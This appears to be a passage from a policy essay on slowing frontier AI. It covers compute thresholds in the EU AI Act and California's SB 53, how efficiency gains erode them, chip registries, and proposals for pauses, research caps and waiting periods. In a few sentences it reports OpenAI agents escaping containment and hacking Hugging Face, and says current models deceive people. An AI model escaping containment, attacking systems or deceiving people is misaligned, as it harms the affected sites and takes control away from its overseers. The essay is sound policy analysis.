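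If American companies stopped improving their models tomorrow, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing models and, judging by their past pace, would reach the same level within about a year. After that they would have to choose their own experiments, and more of these would fail. Their record since 2022 is poor evidence of how fast they could then advance, because they have never had to advance without American progress to follow. Smuggling and renting chips would also help much less under a worldwide restriction, since both depend on other countries having chips to spare.

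Developers might adapt to a worldwide chip shortage better than the Chinese experience suggests. The best-funded laboratories would also have to use compute more efficiently, and with much more of it for experiments than DeepSeek had, they might find methods that Chinese developers have missed. But unlike Chinese developers, they would have no stronger model to copy.

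## Compute thresholds and chip monitoring when other inputs keep improving

Export controls try to keep chips away from certain buyers, but a government can also let developers have chips and regulate how they use them. It usually does this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties or must stop. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for basing rules on compute. Large training runs are hard to hide because they use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Unlike an algorithm or a data set, a chip can't simply be copied, and suppliers can refuse to sell it. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform, and only a few companies can make the best chips.

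All this makes compute easier to control than the other inputs, but it isn't evidence of how much AI will depend on compute in ten years. Sastry and colleagues grant that better hardware and software will make many of their proposals less effective over time. They suggest that rules on compute may affect when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, rather than whether it does.

### Chips and uranium

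Inspectors keep accounts of uranium from the mine to the reactor, and Sastry and colleagues suggest similar accounts for chips, from the factory to the data centre. Chips should be easier to track in one respect, because a single company performs some of the steps in making them, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

In other respects, chips are harder to control than nuclear material. Training a model doesn't use up the chips, so they are more like centrifuges than uranium. Counting an owner's chips therefore shows what they could train, but not what they have already trained. Chips also aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports won't find them. Published information about bomb design has rarely been enough for a country to build a bomb, but anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers set during training, has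 the finished model and doesn't need the compute to train it.

For thresholds, the most important difference between uranium and compute is that physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs. If bomb designers needed only a third as much each year as the year before, the IAEA's unit of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 would fall to about 100 grams in five years, and inspectors could not keep track of such small amounts. AI developers have been cutting the compute they need for a given level of performance at about that pace.

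### What the laws in force require

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. The table lists the main duties.

| Law and training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|
| AI Act, above 10^23 FLOP (a guideline for which models count as general-purpose) | Document the model, summarise its training data, respect copyright |
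| AI Act, above 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, keep the model secure |
| SB 53, above 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, above 10^26, and yearly revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

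European developers have two weeks to notify the Commission, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

None of the thresholds in the table limits how much compute anyone may use for training, but some proposed treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so even supporters of a cap disagree by a factor of 1,000 about where to set it.

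A model can be well above a compute threshold and still cause an incident that the law doesn't cover. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt.

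### How fast a threshold loses its force

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that developers become g times as efficient each year. After t years they need

10^26 / g^t FLOP.

The table shows the result after five years. The last column assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Compute needed after five years | H100s needed to do it in a year |
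|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 33 |
| 10 | 10^21 | One, for about a month |

California's threshold would stop covering new models with this capability almost immediately. The European threshold, which is ten times lower, would cover them for another 5.7 years if efficiency grows 1.5 times a year, 2.1 years if it grows 3 times, and one year if it grows 10 times. In the table's first two rows, a government only has to monitor large data centres, but in the last row it would have to monitor nearly everyone who owns a good chip.

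*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. But how quickly a threshold erodes depends on how fast people with less compute can reproduce an old capability, and Gundlach and colleagues found that small training runs had gained far less from better algorithms. If that holds, erosion should slow as the compute requirement falls. For example, if efficiency triples every year until the requirement reaches 10^25 FLOP and then improves only 1.5-fold a year, the capability needs about 3 × 10^24 FLOP after five years, or seven times as much as in the table.

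Distillation, by contrast, lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the European guidelines try to account for this by requiring the developer of a distilled model to count the compute that went into the original. This works when one company makes both models. But a developer who trains on a rival's outputs usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used, and may not admit to having used those outputs.

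So the slow rates in the table probably apply to a developer starting from scratch with few chips, and the fast rates to one who can learn from a stronger model. Nobody has measured either rate at the scale of the legal thresholds.

### Who reaches a capability first, and who follows

The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

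The length of the delay depends on the same rates. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, a fixed budget buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year. A company with a hundredth of the leader's budget then reaches a capability 3.2 years after the leader, and a group with a hundred-thousandth of that budget reaches it eight years after. If algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.5 times a year, the delays are six and fifteen years.

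A threshold near the frontier can govern the performance effect, because a government knows which few companies are likely to reach a new capability first and can make them test for it and report what they find. Smaller developers who reach the capability later need too little compute for the law to cover them, so the threshold can't govern the access effect. Pilz and colleagues say that oversight of the largest investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They would use that time to prepare, for instance by having the strongest models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that in biology a defender may lose even with the better model.

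The wait can also be much shorter than the formula implies. Z.ai took less than six months to roughly match Claude Mythos Preview at attacking software, but it had far more than a hundredth of its American rivals' compute and could learn from their models. Because Z.ai published its model's weights, people with almost no compute got the capability on the same day.

### Compute spent after training, or in many places

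The shift towards reinforcement learning doesn't weaken the two laws much, because both count a model's cumulative training compute, and SB 53 explicitly includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

Inference, the compute that runs a finished model, is a bigger gap. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference. It suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more inference to make up the difference. These figures are illustrative, but they help show who would benefit.

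Suppose the larger model uses 10^16 FLOP per task, and the smaller one needs a hundred times as much to match it. The smaller model saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10^17 on every task, so the saving is gone after 100 million tasks. A company with many customers would pass that number quickly, so it would do better to train the larger model. Someone who wants to do a thousand harmful tasks would need only 10^21 FLOP to run the smaller model, which one H100 can supply in about a month. A training threshold is therefore a reasonable guide to mass-market products but a poor one to rare, dangerous uses.

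*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. But inference compute depends on the user, so the same model could be above a threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer couldn't know in advance. Peter Barnett points out that if dangerous results take a lot of inference compute, they may be possible only in large data centres that a government is already monitoring. But a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a model is dangerous without much extra inference compute, monitoring would have to cover very small groups of chips.

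Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because the machines exchange updates less often. A rule based on the size of a single data centre could then miss the run. But the run would need at least as many chips as before, about 8,000 H100s for 10^26 FLOP in a year, and an accurate record of chip ownership would still include them. Peter Barnett's suggested responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size and looking for unusual network traffic. Each would affect more people who are doing nothing wrong. Spreading out the work becomes a serious problem mainly when better algorithms have already cut the number of chips needed from thousands to dozens.

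### Repairing the threshold

A government could lower its threshold as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, California's threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years to keep covering what it covers today. That is slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Renting the chips for such a run already costs less than $1 million, so the law would apply to many start-ups and universities.

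California is more likely to raise its threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the definition keeps applying to frontier models, which are using more and more compute. The European Commission may move its threshold in either direction. In Washington, a bill drafted by Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs, and there is pressure to raise it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that this is about a hundredth of the leading models' compute and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

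Sacks is right that a fixed threshold catches more companies over time. If training runs grow 4.5 times a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's training compute crosses any given threshold about three years after the leader. But raising the threshold would exempt new models as capable as those the law once covered. No single number can both rise with the frontier to target new capabilities and fall with efficiency gains to keep covering old ones. The California legislature partly acknowledges this in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It also made the threshold hard to change. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust who was covered, but the California State Assembly's analysis notes that the legislature replaced this power with the yearly recommendations.

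The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects fixed compute thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Such critics would rather test what a model can do. The European Commission can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for independent testing throughout training and deployment, and for powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

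Tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they come later. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before the run starts, while a tester needs a model, and by then somebody may have copied the weights. Peter Barnett adds that no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Tests also miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools or more inference. Some rule also has to determine which of the thousands of new models each year deserve an expensive test, and a compute threshold does this at low cost, even if it does it badly.

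Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. This can cover experiments, internal use and AI agents, which a limit on single training runs leaves out. SB 53 partly does this with a revenue test, whose threshold the legislature raised from $100 million to $500 million during debate. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would still avoid the stricter duties. A Michigan bill instead covers anyone who spends $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending thresholds, like compute thresholds, become less effective as training gets more efficient. DeepSeek's V3 used $5.6 million of chip time, just above the Michigan bill's threshold for a single model, so a slightly more efficient successor could fall below it.

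All these rules depend on knowing where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would record each advanced chip and its owner. Inspectors or devices in the chips could then check whether large clusters were training models or only running them. But monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data, and it gives whoever runs it a great deal of control over an important industry. Governments may also refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. If no monitoring device is trustworthy enough, Peter Barnett proposes, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting foreign inspectors confirm that they are off, which would also end the chips' legitimate use.

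A registry would be much better at tracking new chips than old ones, because new chips come from so few factories. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, chips made after the registry opened would provide about 94% of it three years later. The remaining 6% could still matter. If one owner had all of the roughly 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, and all were H100s, they could perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than Sacks's figure for a leading model today. Peter Barnett rates losing track of hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government that starts counting late will therefore have more missing chips to find, and better algorithms will let each one do more.

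## Pause proposals that restrain one input, and those that restrain several

A limit on training compute becomes less effective each year as algorithms improve, so some people who want to slow AI would restrict research as well. Others would restrict how companies use their newest models to build the next ones, instead of restricting chips. All these proposals also face the problem of backup discoverers, because if one company or country slows down, a rival may get there first.

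### When one company or country stops

In the model of n equal teams, removing one team lengthens the average wait for the first success by the original average wait divided by n − 1. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are equally likely to build some new system, and the first success is two years away on average, the withdrawal of one company adds a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the model treats the companies' successes as independent. The companies share so many methods and suppliers that they tend to reach the same level within months of one another.

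According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

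These figures don't account for what happens once a rival catches up and has nobody left to copy, or for the staff and rented chips that competitors could take over if only one company stopped.

Companies have tried short pauses. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 until at least January. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculated that a six-week delay of this kind delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. During the delay, the company's researchers keep their chips and agents, and they use what they learn in the postponed run.

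In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

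*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* explains that the letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so yet. Their request therefore restrains no input. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

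### Training caps and a ban on research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted one of the most detailed plans for a worldwide halt. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

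Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors would monitor. Many existing models used more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

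To enforce the cap, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how owners use them. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would start with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

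The 16-chip limit shows why Scher and colleagues think compute caps alone would fail. At the speed assumed earlier for thresholds, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, in three years the same chips could match the result of today's 10^24 FLOP run in under ten weeks. If efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, they would still need about a year and a half. At the faster rate, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

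They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress, and another such invention might arrive with little warning. Somebody might also get a quite different approach to AI to work on far fewer chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that small training runs have gained little from better algorithms, which weakens the argument that steady progress would make a cap fail, but a single unusual invention still could.

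The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. To detect violations, governments could interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

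Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would give governments a reason to watch scientists, and inspections could expose secrets. A research ban might also have to be broader than they hope. Patel and Han found that newer text improved models more than newer training recipes did, so a ban on new algorithms would miss much of the progress unless it also covered work on training data. When Gregory Breit's committee censored fission papers in 1940, it only had to stop publication, and American physicists carried on with the research. Stopping AI research itself is much harder, because a small team can do some of it on a few chips.

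AI agents have made the plan harder to enforce since Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. Scher's team warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. By August 2026, agents were doing much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation. Inspectors can interview researchers, but they would have to monitor the chips that run agents to find out what the agents are working on.

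### Slowing AI's work on its successors

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down, and he proposes a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. The fifth element is a speed limit that would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build future ones.

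The wait restrains only the research labour of the newest model. The company keeps its chips, staff, data and older models. Suppose that the new model would make research s times as fast as it was with the old one. If the company has to wait w days, research continues at the old speed during that time, and the delay is

w × (1 − 1/s).

A 90-day wait delays research by 18 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, and by 45 days if it makes research twice as fast. As the speedup grows, the delay approaches the full 90 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when self-improvement is fastest.

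Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that every improvement triggers a wait. If the rule covered only much stronger models, a company could improve its models in small steps and might never have to wait.

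Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, though its safety and security teams can use a new model immediately. Lifland expects that continuing this practice would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. In his example, AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, so the waits would add at most twelve weeks in total.

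A limit on research compute would restrain more, because experiments, agents and training runs all need chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by about a year. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on this research, so the cap would cut its research compute to less than a quarter of its current level. But the company could keep buying chips, and if its total compute doubled every nine months, 15% of the total would match its original research compute after about 19 months.

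Companies could also disguise research as something else. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he also thinks they are fairly easy to game. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants auditors to verify regular reports of how companies use their compute. He argues that even a waiting period needs such reports, since a company could secretly run its newest model on chips that nobody monitors.

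### Banning the result

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported a much stricter proposal in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It would also outlaw any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set clear rules. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress has not passed the bill.

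Developers can't get around a ban on a result by replacing chips with better algorithms, which is an advantage over limits on inputs. But officials have to recognise the forbidden result, preferably before developers build it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. A narrower definition would avoid this problem but might let companies get much closer to superintelligence before the ban stopped them.

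According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. If companies couldn't use AI in research, Anthropic would lose most of its recent acceleration by METR's estimate, but less than half by Tadepalli's. Human researchers would still make progress, and they could use more chips every year.

It would also be hard to decide what to ban. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years on routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, while a future model might build its successor without human involvement. A ban on all such uses would cover ordinary programming tools, but one limited to the most extreme uses might take effect after most of the acceleration had happened.

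| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would restrain | What developers could still increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | As many countries as possible | Large training runs, unmonitored chips, research on general AI | Use of existing models, specialised AI |
| Amodei's waiting period | American frontier companies | Research by the newest model | Chips, staff, data, use of older models |
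| Larsen and Dean's cap | Frontier companies | Share of compute for research | Total compute, staff, data |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Anyone under American law | Superintelligence, and advanced development until rules exist | Chips, electricity |
| Casar's narrower ban | Anyone under American law | AI that builds better AI | Chips, human researchers, data |

### What a delay could buy

A delay may be all that people need, even if Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize are right that restraints only delay a technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers ahead. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so he believes that an extra year or two of safety research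 could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues say that even five years might not be enough. Amodei and Scher's group disagree mainly about how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe, which nobody has a good way to measure.

A delay of a few months could make a real difference even if that problem remains unsolved. Leicht points out that companies may still be patching software against attacks by a model like Mythos when an open version appears, and that Congress can take longer to pass a bill than companies take to produce a new generation of models.

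A delay also leads to deaths if AI would have prevented them. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. In the extreme case where advanced AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still save more people alive today than it killed if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10% needs to believe only that a year's work could remove about a thirteenth of it. Someone who puts it well below 1%, or doubts that a year would help, should reject the delay.

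This calculation leaves out the danger that a restraint creates. A less careful developer might take the lead, or companies might catch up suddenly when the restraint ends. AI Impacts examined the second possibility in its work on overhang.

Governments could give up fewer of AI's benefits by steering it instead of stopping it, as Drago recommends in his reply to the Mechanize essay. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company moves compute from research to its customers, raising their share of its compute from 19% to 51%. People would get more use out of existing AI while new models arrived more slowly. Steering is harder when the same general-purpose model can help find drugs and write the code for its successor.

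### Whether rivals would join

A country that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage in AI compute over China at nine to one. By the formula used earlier for export controls, that ratio gives a lead of about ten months. Suppose American companies slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue as before. China draws level after 20 months, by which time the Americans have made ten months' worth of progress instead of 20. They have delayed the frontier by ten months, the length of their lead. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead, but the total delay would be the same.

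The delay could be longer if China slowed too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect China to slow somewhat even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. If that reduced China's pace by a quarter, the United States could continue at half speed for 40 months before losing its lead, which would delay the frontier by 20 months.

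Parrack is more optimistic because America would keep its compute advantage through the slowdown and could use it to run more AI researchers and experiments. The weak point, which he discusses, is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four American companies divided the country's compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a united Chinese project.

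Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume but go as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would rather continue more slowly and hold China back with tighter export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Scher and colleagues want a delay of decades, and Lifland wants one of many years. No estimate of the American lead is close to that long, so either delay would need China's cooperation.

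### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that the leading companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He prefers product liability, under which people harmed by AI can sue its maker, to official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Sacks also told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they think it necessary.

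The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one, although Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period works against the leader because it holds back whichever company has the strongest new model and gives rivals time to catch up. But a cap on the share of compute used for research would preserve the advantage of whichever company owned the most chips.

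Amodei agrees with Sacks about keeping product liability, and says that obeying the new law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. But he does not think lawsuits are enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Anthropic's own behaviour is a reason to doubt that voluntary restraint would be enough. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race with other companies.

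### Adjustable brakes and full stops

Pausing and pacing differ in how easily a government can change course. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against a complete pause because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful. If governments stop too early, researchers spend the pause studying models from which they can't yet learn much. The alternative is pacing, which uses a restriction that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate or a tax on research compute. A government could combine the two by taxing research compute at a rate that rises with a company's use and setting an absolute limit on that use.

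Leicht would combine limits on inputs with safety tests that companies must pass and limits on how much models may improve at a time. He expects politicians to act after some alarming event whether or not anyone has prepared a good method. He fears that without a good method they will do something crude, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than slow down. Scher and colleagues also want to stop early, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If small accidents come well before large ones, officials can tighten restrictions in time. The attack on Hugging Face gives some hope of this, because it alarmed people in the industry while doing little damage. But somebody must be willing to tighten the restrictions, and each adjustment gives companies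 another chance to lobby for weaker ones.
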